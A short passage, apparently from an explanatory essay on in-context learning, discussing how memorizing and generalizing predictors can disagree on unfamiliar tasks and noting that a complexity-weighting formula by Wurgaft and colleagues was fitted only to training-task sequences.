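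Prompts from outside the training mixture are the hardest case. With many training tasks, the memorizing and generalizing predictors have almost the same training loss but can still disagree about an unfamiliar task, as they did after the five Bs. If their losses were exactly equal, the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues would weight them by complexity alone, much as a posterior would weight them by the prior. But they fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks, so they haven't tested it on unfamiliar tasks, where such a rule would matter most.
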